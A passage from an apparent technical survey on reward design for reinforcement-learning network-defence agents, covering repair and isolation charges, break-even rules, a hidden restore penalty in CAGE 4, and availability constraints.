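Measures that don't depend on users' choices can help interpret the score. Singh and colleagues also report the share of machines free of infection and the rate at which their agents "recover" machines that were already clean. A needless restore raises the second measure even if the user was idle and the reward didn't change.

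### What a count of failures leaves out

Even a precise count of failed requests can be a poor measure of harm. CAGE 4 distinguishes between zones and phases, but within a zone it treats an urgent order the same as a routine page refresh. The count also depends on how people react to an outage, since someone who retries ten times adds ten failures and someone who gives up after the first adds only one.

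Some harm involves no failed request. Restoring a host returns it to an earlier state, which on a real machine can destroy a day's unsaved work. In CAGE 4, the penalties stop as soon as the user can work again. The human testers in the ISEAGE competition can notice such lost work, and the scoring guide advises teams to make sure users' data persists.

The simulated users also have to behave enough like real ones. In CAGE 4 they choose their activities at random and have no working day, so within a phase a restore disrupts about the same amount of work whenever it happens. A real office might lose hours of work to a restore on the afternoon when it runs the payroll, but almost none at three in the morning. An agent trained on the random users would have no reason to wait for the night. Hicks and colleagues recommend basing simulated activity on real logs or statistical models, and including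 harmless but unusual activity that makes detection harder.

Leaving users out of the simulator altogether is worse. The specialists at the November 2025 workshop regard green agents, which simulate legitimate users, as at least as important as realistic attackers. They warn that an agent trained without users may badly disrupt normal traffic. This is expert judgement, and Hicks and colleagues do not estimate how much disruption to expect. The reasoning is sound, though, because cutting off a connection appears harmless if nobody in the simulator needs it.

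Simulated users prevent an agent from disrupting legitimate work only if the disruption affects its reward. In Kim and Choi's version of CAGE 2, users connect to services and sometimes scan the network much as an attacker would. The agent has to distinguish their activity from the attacker's, but it loses no points when it interrupts their work.

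## Charging for repairs and deployments, and when a repair pays

Long before researchers trained defenders by reinforcement learning, they compared the cost of a response with the damage from an attack. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (2002), Lee, Fan and colleagues proposed responding if the damage would be at least as large as the cost of responding, and otherwise only logging the attack.

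To apply the rule, they gave each type of attack a damage score and a response score. An attacker who gains root access remotely does 100 points of damage and takes 60 points to deal with. A quick port scan does 2 and takes 5, so it is only logged. They multiply the damage score by the importance of the target, from 1 for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall. They suggest scaling the response score in the same way, but then the multiplier cancels out and the decision depends only on the type of attack.

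Lee and colleagues tested this on traffic from a simulated military network. The total cost would have been 38,256 points if every attack had been ignored, and 24,046 with perfect detection and the rule. Their best model's total was 24,646 with the rule, and 27,105 when it responded to everything it classified as an attack. Scans are the only attacks in their table for which responding has a higher cost than ignoring, so the rule's whole saving came from not responding to suspected scans. The calculation assumed that the right response prevents all the damage.

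The costs are rough estimates. Where damage and response are hard to measure on the same scale, Lee and colleagues suggest deciding which attacks to ignore and then choosing response costs that produce that result. This is a reasonable way to write down an organisation's priorities, but costs chosen this way aren't evidence that the priorities are right.

Toth and Kruegel criticised response systems as inflexible for tying each type of attack to a fixed countermeasure. Stakhanova, Basu and Wong (2007) compared the cost of deploying a response with the damage from an intrusion left alone, and adjusted later choices according to which responses had worked. In *The Methodology for Evaluating Response Cost for Intrusion Response*, Strasburg, Stakhanova and colleagues rated each response on its daily running cost, how well it suited the intrusion, and its effect on what the system could do.

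Changing a cost in Lee and colleagues' decision module could change its behaviour immediately, because the module looked up costs each time it made a decision. A reinforcement-learning agent normally learns the costs during training, so someone has to retrain it if the cost of a repair changes.

### Published prices

An action charge in a reward function is a single number that can cover several kinds of cost. Lee and colleagues' response cost includes working time lost by the response team and the machine's user, as well as downtime for repairs and patching. They kept computing costs separate because they had no common unit for processing time and damage. An action charge can also include computing and, on industrial equipment, wear from repeated stops and starts.

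The table compares the charges in four reward functions. A plus sign marks a reward. The Yawning Titan charges and the simplified version come from Bates and colleagues. The industrial charges come from *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026), the KTH study of an agent that protects a replica of a water-tank plant. "OT" stands for operational technology, the computers that run physical processes.

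| Action | Yawning Titan | Simplified Yawning Titan | CAGE 2 | KTH plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore or reset | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 per host, 3 per tank process |
| Clear out an intruder without a full restore | 0.5 | – | 0 | – |
| Make a node less vulnerable | 0.5 | – | – | – |
| Isolate | 10 | – | – | – |
| Reconnect | 0 | – | – | – |
| Add a deceptive node or decoy | 8 | 0.25 | 0 | – |
| Scan or analyse | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
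| Do nothing | +0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Penalties for deception differ the most. In Yawning Titan, the penalty for adding a deceptive node equals that of eight restores. Bates and colleagues set the penalty for a decoy at half that of a restore, reasoning that rebuilding a machine is more disruptive than briefly disturbing one of its services. CAGE 2 has no penalty for decoys. Part of the gap makes sense, because adding a whole fake machine takes more work than adding a fake service to an existing one. But Yawning Titan's penalties come without a justification, so we can't tell whether the figure of eight reflects hardware, staff time or a guess.

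Rewarding an agent for doing nothing effectively penalises every other action. In Yawning Titan, an agent that restores a node loses 1 point and also forgoes the 0.5 it would have earned by doing nothing, so the effective penalty is 1.5. A scan has no penalty of its own, but the agent still forgoes the 0.5. Over 100 steps an idle agent collects 50 points, and it keeps them all as long as the attacker holds no more than 30% of the network.

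Yawning Titan also awards 4 points for each unit by which the agent reduces a node's vulnerability. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 earns 1.6 points, and the action is charged at 0.5. The agent therefore gains 1.1 points immediately, whether or not anyone would have attacked that node.

### One-off and recurring charges

Each charge in the table is applied once, when the agent acts. This suits a reboot, which is over quickly, or the call-out of a technician, but it suits isolation badly because users remain cut off until someone reconnects the machine.

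Yawning Titan's agent loses 10 points for isolating a node, whether the isolation lasts one step or a hundred. If the agent never reconnects the node, the penalty averages 0.1 points per step when it isolates the node at the start of a 100-step episode, and 1 point per step when it does so with ten steps left. The agent therefore has an incentive to isolate early or not at all, and no incentive to restore service to users by reconnecting the node quickly.

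A recurring charge avoids this by penalising the agent at every step while the disruption lasts. Nyberg and colleagues apply one to machines that their defender has switched off. A recurring charge also suits decoys that need upkeep, since the daily running cost in Strasburg and colleagues' method continues for as long as a response is in place. Some actions need both a one-off and a recurring charge. A fake server, for example, takes work to set up and then more work every week to keep it convincing.

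### The break-even rule

Whether a one-off repair is worthwhile depends on how long the compromise would otherwise last. Suppose that a host is compromised with probability p, that a compromise loses the agent L points per step, and that k steps remain. If the agent leaves the host alone, its expected loss is p × L × k. If it repairs the host, it loses the charge c. The repair pays when

p × L × k > c

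or, put in terms of time, when k is greater than c / (p × L).

In CAGE 2, the defender loses 1 point for restoring a machine. For each step that an attacker has root access, it loses 0.1 points on a user's host and 1 point on a server. When p is 0.5, restoring a user's host is worthwhile only if more than 20 steps remain, while restoring a server is worthwhile if more than 2 remain. The table applies the same calculation to the other penalties. In the KTH plant, an attacker who has "exploited" a host can log in to it, and one who has "inspected" it has also learned how to control the tanks from there.

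| Target | Repair charge | Loss per step | Steps needed at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 2, user's host | 1 | 0.1 | More than 20 |
| CAGE 2, server | 1 | 1 | More than 2 |
| CAGE 2, operational server under repeated Impact | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Yawning Titan, node above the 30% threshold | 1.5 | 1 | More than 3 |
| Simplified Yawning Titan, node | 0.5 | 1 | More than 1 |
| KTH, exploited host | 2 | 1.5 | More than 2.7 |
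| KTH, inspected host | 2 | 3.5 | More than 1.1 |
| KTH, corrupted tank process | 3 | 10 | 1 |

The Yawning Titan row includes the reward the agent would have received for doing nothing. It also assumes that the attacker holds well over 30% of the nodes, because closer to that threshold, restoring a single node can bring the attacker's share back to 30% and cancel the penalty for all the other nodes too.

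The rule also predicts odd behaviour near the end of an episode. In CAGE 2, restoring a user's host with ten steps left saves at most 1 point, which equals the charge for restoring it. Even if the agent is certain that red holds the host, it gains nothing by restoring it unless red threatens something more valuable. This is one form of the short-term bias that fixed episodes create.

Bates and colleagues provide some evidence on how much a small charge for actions changes behaviour. They trained agents in a simplified version of Yawning Titan, using two different rewards. Both rewards deducted 1 point per step for each compromised node, but only one also charged for actions. The table shows the average number of actions per 100-step episode, over networks of 2 to 50 nodes.

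| Order of play | Restores, no charge | Restores, with charges | Decoys, no charge | Decoys, with charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red first | 88.4 | 81.3 | 11.6 | 18.7 |
| Blue first | 59.8 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 58.0 |
| Random | 89.4 | 80.7 | 10.6 | 17.9 |

The charges made agents restore nodes less and use more decoys, which carried half the charge. The average number of compromised nodes hardly changed, at 6.29 without charges and 6.21 with them. When red moved first, the agents still restored nodes on most steps. This is as expected from the rule, because removing a compromise that is certain to be there makes up for the half-point charge for a restore within one step.

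### What the rule leaves out

The calculation treats each host separately. An intruder on a low-value machine may use it to reach a high-value one, and the repair then saves more than p × L × k. Suppose that in CAGE 2 red holds a user's host with probability p = 0.5 and ten steps remain. Restoring the host saves an expected 0.5 points directly, which is less than the charge. If leaving red there would also give it a 20% chance of carrying out one Impact, the expected saving rises to 0.5 × (1 + 2) = 1.5 points, and the repair is worthwhile.

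Reinfection reduces the value of a repair. If the attacker would retake the host after five steps, a repair gains only five clean steps, however long the episode. In CAGE 2, restoring a user's host is then not worthwhile on the direct penalty alone, even when compromise is certain, because five clean steps save only 0.5 points. Restoring a server is still worthwhile if p is above 0.2.

Discounting makes later losses count for less, so it also weakens the case for repair. With a discount factor γ, the condition becomes

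p × L × (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ) > c

At γ = 0.99, repairing the user's host with p at 0.5 needs a little over 22 steps to be worthwhile, instead of 20. At γ = 0.9, it is never worthwhile, because the discounted loss can never exceed 0.5 points. The discount factor, which is unrelated to the organisation's priorities, can therefore stop an agent from ever repairing ordinary users' machines just to avoid the losses on those machines.

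The rule also gives the agent only two choices, when it could investigate first. Suppose that an analysis is free, takes one step and always gives the right answer, and that a confirmed compromise would be worth repairing. The agent then loses p × L while it investigates, and pays the repair charge only if it finds an intruder. This beats an immediate repair when

p < c / (c + L)

Under CAGE 2's reward values, the agent should analyse a server before restoring it if p is below 0.5, and a user's host if p is below about 0.91. If the operational server is under repeated Impact, the agent should restore it immediately unless p is below about 0.08. In practice, analysis can miss intruders, which lowers these thresholds.

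### Resetting a live process on uncertain evidence

The hardest quantity to supply is p, and the KTH plant shows one way to estimate it. The attacker starts in the office network and tries to break into one of three supervisory computers, from which it can tamper with two water tanks. The agent sees only six packet counts every 30 seconds and can reset one computer, one tank process or the whole system. A reset reboots the target and changes its address and login credentials.

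Le and Stadler first had to learn how attacks affect packet counts. They attacked the replica for 14 days and recorded 40,000 periods of traffic, including normal work by simulated staff. Learning how traffic varied with every combination of system state and defensive action would have taken about 100 million measurements, so they learned only how it varied with the attacker's latest action.

Their best agent uses a particle filter to keep a running estimate of p for each stage of the attack. The filter holds 500 guesses about the state of the plant. At each step it moves every guess forward using a model of how attacks progress, then favours the guesses that best explain the new packet counts. If 100 of the 500 guesses have the attacker ready to control the tanks from a particular computer, the agent estimates a 20% probability of that. A neural network uses these probabilities to choose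 the action.

Le and Stadler compared the learned agent with a threshold rule that used the same kind of estimate. The rule multiplies the probability of each stage by its cost for one step and resets the machine if the total exceeds a threshold based on the reset charge. Suppose that 150 guesses have a computer merely scanned, 250 have it exploited and 100 have it inspected. At 0.2, 1.5 and 3.5 points for these stages, the expected cost is

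0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1.51 points per step

If the threshold equals the 2-point reset charge, an agent following the rule waits. Two steps at the same risk would lose it 3.02 points, so an agent that looks further ahead would reset the computer now. At that threshold, an agent following the rule would never reset a computer that it knew the attacker had only exploited, because one step in that state loses 1.5 points.

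In simulation, the learned agent beat the threshold rule against all three scripted attackers: one that went straight for the tanks, one that explored first and one that avoided recently reset machines. It also came close to an agent that could see all the attacker's actions. The first result is less impressive because the threshold rule was short-sighted, and one that counted several future steps might have closed some of the gap. The comparison with the all-seeing agent is stronger evidence, and it held on the replica, where Le and Stadler ran 20 episodes against each attacker. Costs on the replica were higher than in simulation.

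Help Net Security points out that the model used to update the agent's 500 guesses includes a description of the attacker. If an intruder behaves differently, the agent's probabilities could be wrong, and it would then reset healthy machines or wait too long to reset compromised ones, even though the penalties in its reward hadn't changed.

The penalties can also favour a drastic response. Suppose the agent knows that an attacker controls one computer, has corrupted one tank, and will tamper again whenever it can. If the agent resets the computer and then the tank, it loses 15 points, made up of 2 for the computer, 3 for the tank and 10 for the extra step in which the tank stays corrupted. Resetting the tank first leaves the attacker free to corrupt it again. Resetting the whole system ends the attack in one step and loses only 12 points, although it also restarts two healthy computers and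 a healthy tank.

That may be the right choice for two small tanks. In a real plant, stopping everything at once could do far more harm than stopping the same machines one at a time, and adding up a fixed charge per machine can't capture that difference. The model also assumes that every reset takes effect immediately. Le and Stadler leave operational safety to future work, so their results don't show that an agent could safely reset a working plant.

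### The charge missing from CAGE 4's reward tables

CAGE 4's guide omits the restore penalty that Singh and colleagues mention, but Rice and colleagues found it in the code. The team loses 1 point each time an agent requests a restore. A comment in the code calls this a flat penalty for the host's downtime. No other blue action carries a penalty.

Their November 2026 audit measured how much this matters for KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two CAGE 4 defenders whose code and trained networks are public. KEEP represents the computer network as a graph, and H-MARL Expert is the hierarchical team built by Singh and colleagues. Each played 100 episodes on the same set of starting conditions.

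| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Restores requested per episode | 77.46 | 37.20 |
| Share of the loss due to restore charges | 41.4% | 27.3% |
| Score without the restore charge | −109.86 | −99.23 |

H-MARL Expert leads KEEP by 50.89 points, of which 40.3 come from the difference in restore charges. KEEP's extra restores may have prevented losses elsewhere in the score, so they weren't necessarily wasted. But a reader who knew only the published penalties would probably take the gap to mean that H-MARL Expert protected users better or stopped more attacks. Without the charge, the gap is about 10.6 points. Rice and colleagues saw a difference of up to 14.9 points between runs of KEEP that differed only in the policy's random choices.

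KEEP restores many clean machines, about 42 per episode. Rice and colleagues found that an intruder was present in 45.6% of its completed restores. That is much better than choosing at random, since intruders held 18.9% of the machines it could restore. Whether restoring the clean machines was a mistake depends on the penalties in the reward. If a missed intruder is penalised heavily enough, restoring a host that is probably clean can be the right decision.

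The restore charge matters less when attacks do more damage. Against an attacker that Rice and colleagues designed to concentrate on Impact, KEEP lost about 1,116 points per episode, and restore charges made up only 6.6% of that loss.

### Paying for repairs that never happen

The simulator also deducts a point for restores that it doesn't carry out. While an agent is busy with a restore or another slow action, the simulator discards any new order to it without an error message. The observation described in the guide doesn't include whether the agent is busy.

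KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid this because their developers added a check that reads the busy signal from elsewhere in the simulator. When Rice and colleagues switched the checks off, KEEP's score fell to −286.90 and H-MARL Expert's to −282.41. H-MARL Expert carried out the same actions as before in all 100 episodes, so its entire loss of 145.98 points came from restores that the simulator discarded.

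A second test shows how misleading the resulting score can be. Rice and colleagues added a supervisor to KEEP that could see every intruder and ordered a restore wherever it found one. When it sent orders without checking whether the agent was busy, it issued about 402 orders per episode, of which about 74 ran, and the team scored 333 points worse than KEEP alone. When it waited until agents were free, the team carried out the same actions in every episode and scored about the same as KEEP. From the first result alone, a reader might conclude that perfect information about intruders made the defence much worse.

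Agents can also learn from the faulty charge. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch with and without its busy check, in four pairs of runs. The agents trained without the check were ahead after 100 training updates but behind from 200 to 400, even when both groups had the check during testing. After 400 updates, agents trained and tested without the check still sent about 152 restores per episode to busy agents. The check also changes how training assigns rewards to decisions, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the charge.

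The hidden charge makes published results hard to compare. Rice and colleagues point to HC-MARL, another hierarchical defender. Its developers report an average score of −146.2 and, in a separate set of trials, about 232 restores per episode. The charge for that many restores would exceed the reported loss, so either the published score leaves the charge out or the agent restored far less often in the runs that produced the score.

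In 2024, the organisers heard about an inconsistency in how the simulator applied action charges. They replied that they would update the documentation but probably leave the code alone, because changing it would make agents impossible to compare after the challenge. Rice and colleagues still found no restore charge in the guide's reward tables. They recommend listing it, charging only for orders that the simulator accepts, and telling agents when they are busy. They also want researchers to publish the number of restores next to each score, so that readers can separate the charge from the rest of the score without any change to the simulator.

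### Charging twice for the same outage

CAGE 4's charge would count some downtime twice even if it applied only to completed restores, because the team already loses points when a user can't work on a host that is being rebuilt.

The flat one-point charge matters most when a repair disrupts users least. By the earlier estimate, restoring a host in Operational Zone A loses an average of 3.3 points in phase 1, and the charge raises this loss by 30%. In phase 2A, the same restore loses 16.7 points, and the charge adds only 6%. If the user is idle throughout the restore, the charge is the only loss. An agent trained with this charge will leave some intruders alone even though removing them would save users more work than it interrupts.

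Lee and colleagues' 2002 model has a similar weakness. For a false alarm, it adds a penalty for disrupting legitimate activity to the response cost, which already includes downtime for repairs. If a needless response takes a web server offline, the total can include the same outage twice.

A reward function can double-count attacks as well as repairs. Le and Stadler deduct 3.5 points per step when an attacker is ready to tamper with a tank, and another 10 once the tank is corrupted. They increase the penalty at each stage to encourage early action. But an agent that plans ahead already has a reason to act early, because it expects the 10-point losses. Unless an intruder's presence on the computer is itself a harm worth 3.5 points per step, the agent will reset computers sooner than the harm to the tanks justifies.

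A flat repair charge isn't double charging if it covers something the other terms miss. For example, CAGE 4's count of failed work doesn't include a technician's time or lost files. A designer could restore clean hosts in a simulator with no attacker, measure the points lost through users' failed work, and use the flat charge only for what this figure leaves out.

Keeping a flat charge during training can also help because, as with CAGE 2's fixed penalty, the agent can learn from it faster than from losses measured through simulated users. A designer who keeps the charge for this reason can leave it out of the final score, so that the evaluation counts each outage only once.

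## When switching services off scores best, and how to prevent it

An attacker can reinfect a machine that the agent has rebuilt, but not one that the agent has cut off from the network. If outages carry only a small penalty, the agent may score best by isolating everything. *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations* (Nyberg and Johnson, 2023) describes the extreme case. A defender whose only goal is to protect its assets could get the best possible score by shutting off all access at the start, because the attacker would have nothing left to do, even though legitimate users would also lose access.

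### A penalty for every defence left on

Nyberg and Johnson designed their reward to prevent this. They represent the network as an attack graph. Each node is a step the attacker can take, such as guessing a password, and each edge leads from one step to another that it makes possible. Every attack step takes a random amount of time. Some steps are "flags", which the attacker wants to capture. At each time step, the defender can switch on one defence, such as a firewall rule, or do nothing. A defence blocks the attack steps directly behind it, and the defender can't switch it off.

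The reward at each time step is

reward = − c_d × (defences switched on) − c_f × (flags captured in this step)

The defence penalty c_d represents the downtime a defence causes, and is 1 point for every step the defence is on. The flag penalty c_f applies once, when the attacker captures the flag. Nyberg and Johnson set it to 1.5 times the total time needed to complete all the attack steps, so that losing a flag would be worse than switching on a defence at the start.

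If that total were 20 steps, the penalty for losing a flag would be 30 points. The agent would lose 20 points by keeping one defence on for all 20 steps, but only 6 by waiting until step 15 to switch it on. It therefore has a reason to protect the flag, but also to wait until an attack on the flag looks likely.

The agent learned through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, using alerts from an unreliable detector. Averaged over 15 combinations of false-alarm and missed-alarm rates, it scored −50. A "tripwire" rule, which switched on a defence whenever an alert appeared for a step that the defence protected, scored −73. A policy that chose defences at random scored −72.

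The random policy switches on another defence at every step until there are none left to add, so in effect it gradually shuts everything down. Its poor score suggests that a full shutdown was not a good strategy under this reward, although one that began with the most exposed flags might have scored better.

The learned agent did worse on larger networks, losing to the tripwire rule on graphs with 40, 60 and 80 attack steps. Nyberg and Johnson used the same training settings for every size, which may explain part of this. They also point to a problem unrelated to the penalties. The trained policy chooses its actions at random, with learned probabilities, and no defence can be undone. If it has a 1% chance per step of switching on a needless defence, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Given enough time, it could switch on every defence even if the attacker did nothing.

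### The shutdown condition

A simple model with one service shows when isolation scores best. Suppose that active defence loses the agent an expected h points per step, counting both the remaining harm from attacks and the penalties for repairs. Isolating the service stops those losses but carries a one-off charge of c, plus d points for each step of downtime. If T steps remain, isolation scores better when

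hT > c + dT

If h > d, this is the same as T > c / (h − d). If h ≤ d, isolation never scores better. The numbers below are illustrative.

| h | c | d | T | Loss under active defence | Loss under isolation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 8 | 10 | Active defence |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 10 | Isolation |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.15 | 100 | 20 | 25 | Active defence |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.15 | 300 | 60 | 55 | Isolation |
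| 0.2 | 10 | 0.25 | 300 | 60 | 85 | Active defence |

Without a penalty for downtime, the one-off penalty deters isolation for only 50 steps. Yawning Titan's 10-point penalty for isolating a node is one example of a one-off penalty. Tripling it would raise the limit to 150 steps, but a working network runs indefinitely, so any one-off penalty is eventually too small. Adding a downtime penalty of 0.15 points per step to the original one-off penalty raises the limit to 200 steps. A downtime penalty above 0.2 points per step removes the incentive to isolate, however long the episode.

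Discounting also changes the limit. At γ = 0.99, the one-off charge deters isolation for 69 steps instead of 50. At γ = 0.9, the discounted losses under active defence cannot exceed 2 points, so the agent never isolates the service. A designer who raises γ to give slow attacks more weight could therefore make shutdown the higher-scoring choice without changing any penalty.

The value of h also depends on how well the agent defends, and an untrained agent defends badly. Suppose h is 1 point per step before training and would be 0.2 after it, with c at 10 and d at 0.5. Over 100 steps, the untrained agent loses 100 points by defending and 60 by isolating the service. A trained agent would lose only 20 by defending. But if the agent learns early to isolate the service in every episode, it will see few attacks and may never learn to defend against them. A stronger attacker also raises h, so a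 downtime charge that deters shutdown against one attacker may be too low against another.

A penalty per isolated node can also be too small when one node connects many services. If isolating a gateway that connects 20 such services incurs a one-off penalty of 10 points but saves 4 points per step, the savings exceed the penalty within three steps, even though 20 services are down. Penalising failed work by simulated users, as CAGE 4 does, avoids this because every interrupted service adds to the loss.

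### Episodes that end early

A high penalty for downtime deters an agent from shutting down a service only if it continues for as long as the service is down. Hicks and colleagues distinguish episodes of fixed length from those that end on a condition such as a win or a loss. If isolating the service counts as defeating the attacker and ends the episode, the penalty stops too.

With h at 0.2, c at 10 and d at 0.5, isolation loses 60 points over a full 100 steps, while active defence loses 20. If isolation ends the episode one step later, it loses only 10.5 points and scores better than active defence, because the reward leaves out the remaining steps, when users would still be cut off.

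Nyberg and Johnson's episodes end when the attacker has no steps left to attempt, which could give the defender an incentive to switch services off to end an episode early. This incentive was probably weak in their graphs. They note that the attacker can keep moving through the undefended steps even when every defence is on, and episodes lasted 15 steps on average with the random policy, compared with 13 for the learned agent. They suggest a time limit for the attacker to keep episodes short on large graphs. To deter shutdown, a designer would need to run every episode to a fixed length, or subtract the downtime penalty for all remaining steps when an episode ends early.

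Bonuses for survival can favour isolation too. Under Collyer and colleagues' reward, an agent that loses the high-value node incurs the 100-point deduction and, because the episode ends, misses the 100-point bonus, so protecting the node is worth 200 points. If isolating the node carried a one-off penalty of 10 points, it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing the node by more than 5 percentage points. Symes Thompson and colleagues used fixed-length episodes without high-value nodes, so they needed neither the deduction nor the bonus.

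### When doing nothing scores best

If every action carries a large penalty, the agent may learn to do nothing. It is choosing between the losses from defending the service, isolating it and leaving the attacker alone. In this example, 100 steps remain and an undefended service loses 0.5 points per step. Active defence reduces this to 0.05 but needs a repair every ten steps. Isolation incurs a single 10-point penalty.

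| Repair charge | Downtime charge per step | Active defence | Isolation | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 65 | 25 | 50 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 65 | 70 | 50 |

Changing one penalty to correct one behaviour can easily produce another. In the top row of the table, active defence loses the fewest points. Raising the repair penalty makes isolation the best choice, so a designer who wants fewer interruptions could cause a permanent one. Raising the downtime penalty as well makes doing nothing the best choice. A real agent might respond by repairing less often, which the table leaves out, but the designer would still have to weigh the three losses against each other.

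A mismatch between one-off and recurring penalties has the same effect. In Nyberg and Johnson's reward, the agent loses points at every step a defence is on, but only once for a captured flag. If they had fixed the flag penalty at 30 points, an agent that switched on a defence at the start of a 60-step episode would lose 60 points, so it would do better to give up the flag. Linking the flag penalty to the total attack time avoids this.

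Doing nothing can score well outside simulators too, as it did against one attacker in the cyber-range test by Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues.

Designers can check for both failures before training by running one policy that never acts and another that isolates everything on the first step, then comparing their scores with that of a simple rule such as the tripwire. If either extreme beats the rule, an agent trained on that reward is likely to learn that policy. Neither test takes long, and readers could also use the results to see how much of a published score an agent could have earned by doing nothing.

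### What trained agents have done

Researchers have measured excessive repairs in trained agents. In CAGE 4, for example, KEEP restored clean machines. In CAGE 2, Bates and colleagues found that agents trained on the standard reward, which penalises restores, restored machines more often than agents trained without that penalty, so the penalty alone does not guarantee fewer restores.

The evidence on isolation is more limited. In *Causally aware reinforcement learning agents for autonomous cyber defence*, Purves, Kyriakopoulos and colleagues (2024) trained agents in Yawning Titan with two kinds of reward, one of which aimed to avoid disrupting high-value nodes. With that reward, their agent, which modelled what causes its rewards, improved on the number of isolated nodes by 17% over a standard agent and by 18% over one that used a neural-network model. It also won more games.

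This suggests that agents can defend well while isolating fewer machines. But the percentages compare different learning methods, so they do not show how much the reward contributed. They also do not show whether the other agents isolated two nodes or most of the network. Bates and colleagues add that the study did not examine worst-case results or how much they varied between training runs.

Agents can also isolate nodes selectively. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019), the reward depended partly on how many nodes the critical servers could still reach, so cutting everything off would have scored badly. The reward also took account of newly compromised nodes and the cost of moving a server elsewhere. In one network, the best defence isolated four nodes and preserved 92 out of 100.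 In another, it isolated five and preserved 82.

None of these studies reports a trained agent that shut down a whole network to improve its score. Designers have mainly anticipated this failure. Nyberg and Johnson raise it to explain their downtime penalty, and Andrew and colleagues give a similar reason for penalising isolation in Yawning Titan. Both teams added the penalty before training, so their results don't show what an agent would have done without it. The reasoning is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by training the same agent with the isolation penalty set to zero and counting the outages.

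### Removing and masking actions

The surest way to stop an agent isolating machines is to remove the action. CAGE 2 does this, as its defender can restore a machine but not isolate one. This works whatever the penalties are and however badly training goes. But it also means the agent cannot cut a connection to contain a fast-spreading infection, when that may be the right response.

Masking is more flexible. At each step, a rule written by the designer limits which actions the agent can take. It could forbid isolating the payroll server, or allow at most two isolated machines at a time. A designer could also mask isolation early in training, so that the agent learns to defend before it can shut the service down. A mask meant as a safety limit needs to stay in place after training, because without it the agent can take the forbidden actions.

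A rule against switching services off is hard to write. A limit of two isolated machines does little if one of them is the gateway, and an agent that can't isolate a server may still keep it offline by repeatedly restoring it. For policies that sample their actions, Nyberg and Johnson suggest two simpler limits: switching on a defence only if its probability passes a threshold, or always taking the most likely action. Either would prevent occasional accidents but wouldn't stop an agent that had learned to prefer shutdown.

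### Ranking the objectives

Another approach is to rank the objectives instead of weighting them. Under a lexicographic ordering, the agent compares policies on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties, so no improvement on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one.

A strict ordering that puts security first brings back the original problem, because total shutdown prevents the most compromises. If availability comes first, the agent becomes too reluctant to act. Suppose one policy keeps services running 99.9% of the time but leaves intruders in the network for 30 hours a month, while another keeps services running 99.8% of the time and leaves intruders in for only 2 hours. Most organisations would choose the second policy, but an agent that ranks availability above security would choose the 99.9% policy.

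A minimum availability requirement solves this. If anything above 99.5% is good enough, both policies pass and the agent can choose the one with fewer intrusions. The order of the objectives then matters much less than where the organisation sets the minimum.

### Availability floors and their price

Constrained optimisation trains the agent to minimise losses from attacks and repairs while keeping availability at or above a set minimum. Setting that minimum in effect selects a point on the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't improve on one objective without getting worse on another.

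A common method turns the constraint back into a penalty. The agent minimises

attack and repair losses + λ × downtime

where λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty for each step of downtime. The designer sets the floor and the algorithm finds λ. When availability falls below the floor, the algorithm raises λ. When availability is comfortably above it, the algorithm lowers λ again.

In the example with h = 0.2, c = 10 and 100 steps, active defence loses 20 points and isolation loses 10 + 100λ. At λ = 0, the agent isolates the service and availability drops to zero. The algorithm then raises λ, and the agent switches to active defence once λ passes 0.1. The multiplier penalises downtime just as the charge d does, but the designer doesn't have to guess its size.

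A floor on average availability still allows complete outages. In the example, if the floor is 90% and active defence causes no downtime, the agent scores best by isolating the service for the whole of one episode in ten. This reduces the average loss from 20 points to 19, but leaves users with no service during those episodes. An organisation that would not accept this needs a floor for each episode, or a limit on how long any one outage can last. It also needs a floor for each important service, because average availability across the network can be high even if the payroll system never works.

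Sometimes no policy can meet the floor, for example during an attack that would take services down whatever the defender did. The algorithm then keeps raising λ, and the agent may give up every defensive action that interrupts users, including those that would shorten the attack. Even when training succeeds, it guarantees the floor only for the simulated network.

### Repairing nodes and adding spares

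*Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) applies an availability floor to a service that runs as identical copies on several machines, or nodes. A client accepts an answer only when enough nodes return the same one, so the service can keep working while an attacker controls a few of them. To tolerate f compromised or crashed nodes while rebuilding up to k others, the service needs at least 2f + 1 + k nodes. For example, it needs at least six nodes to tolerate two failures while one node is under repair.

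The TOLERANCE system splits decisions between two levels. A controller on each node decides whether to rebuild it, and a central controller decides whether to add another node. Neither can shut the service down, so the design removes the most dangerous action as well as setting a minimum level of availability.

At each 60-second step, the node controller either waits or recovers the node by replacing its software container with a clean one. The costs are

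| State of the node | Wait | Recover |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 1 |
| Compromised | η | 1 |

The weight η sets the penalty for one time step of compromise relative to the penalty for one recovery. Hammar and Stadler use η = 2. The controller can't observe whether the node is compromised, so it estimates the probability b from security alerts. Waiting has an expected immediate penalty of ηb, and recovery has a penalty of 1. On that step alone, recovery is better when b is above 1/η, which is 50% for η = 2.

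Recovery also has later benefits, because an intruder left in place will probably still be there at the next step. If W is the expected future saving from recovering now, the controller should recover when

b ≥ (1 − W) / η

With η at 2 and W at 0.4, the threshold falls from 50% to 30%. This is the break-even rule for repairs, extended to account for the future. Hammar and Stadler prove that a threshold of this kind is optimal under fairly mild assumptions, one of which is that serious alerts become more likely during an intrusion.

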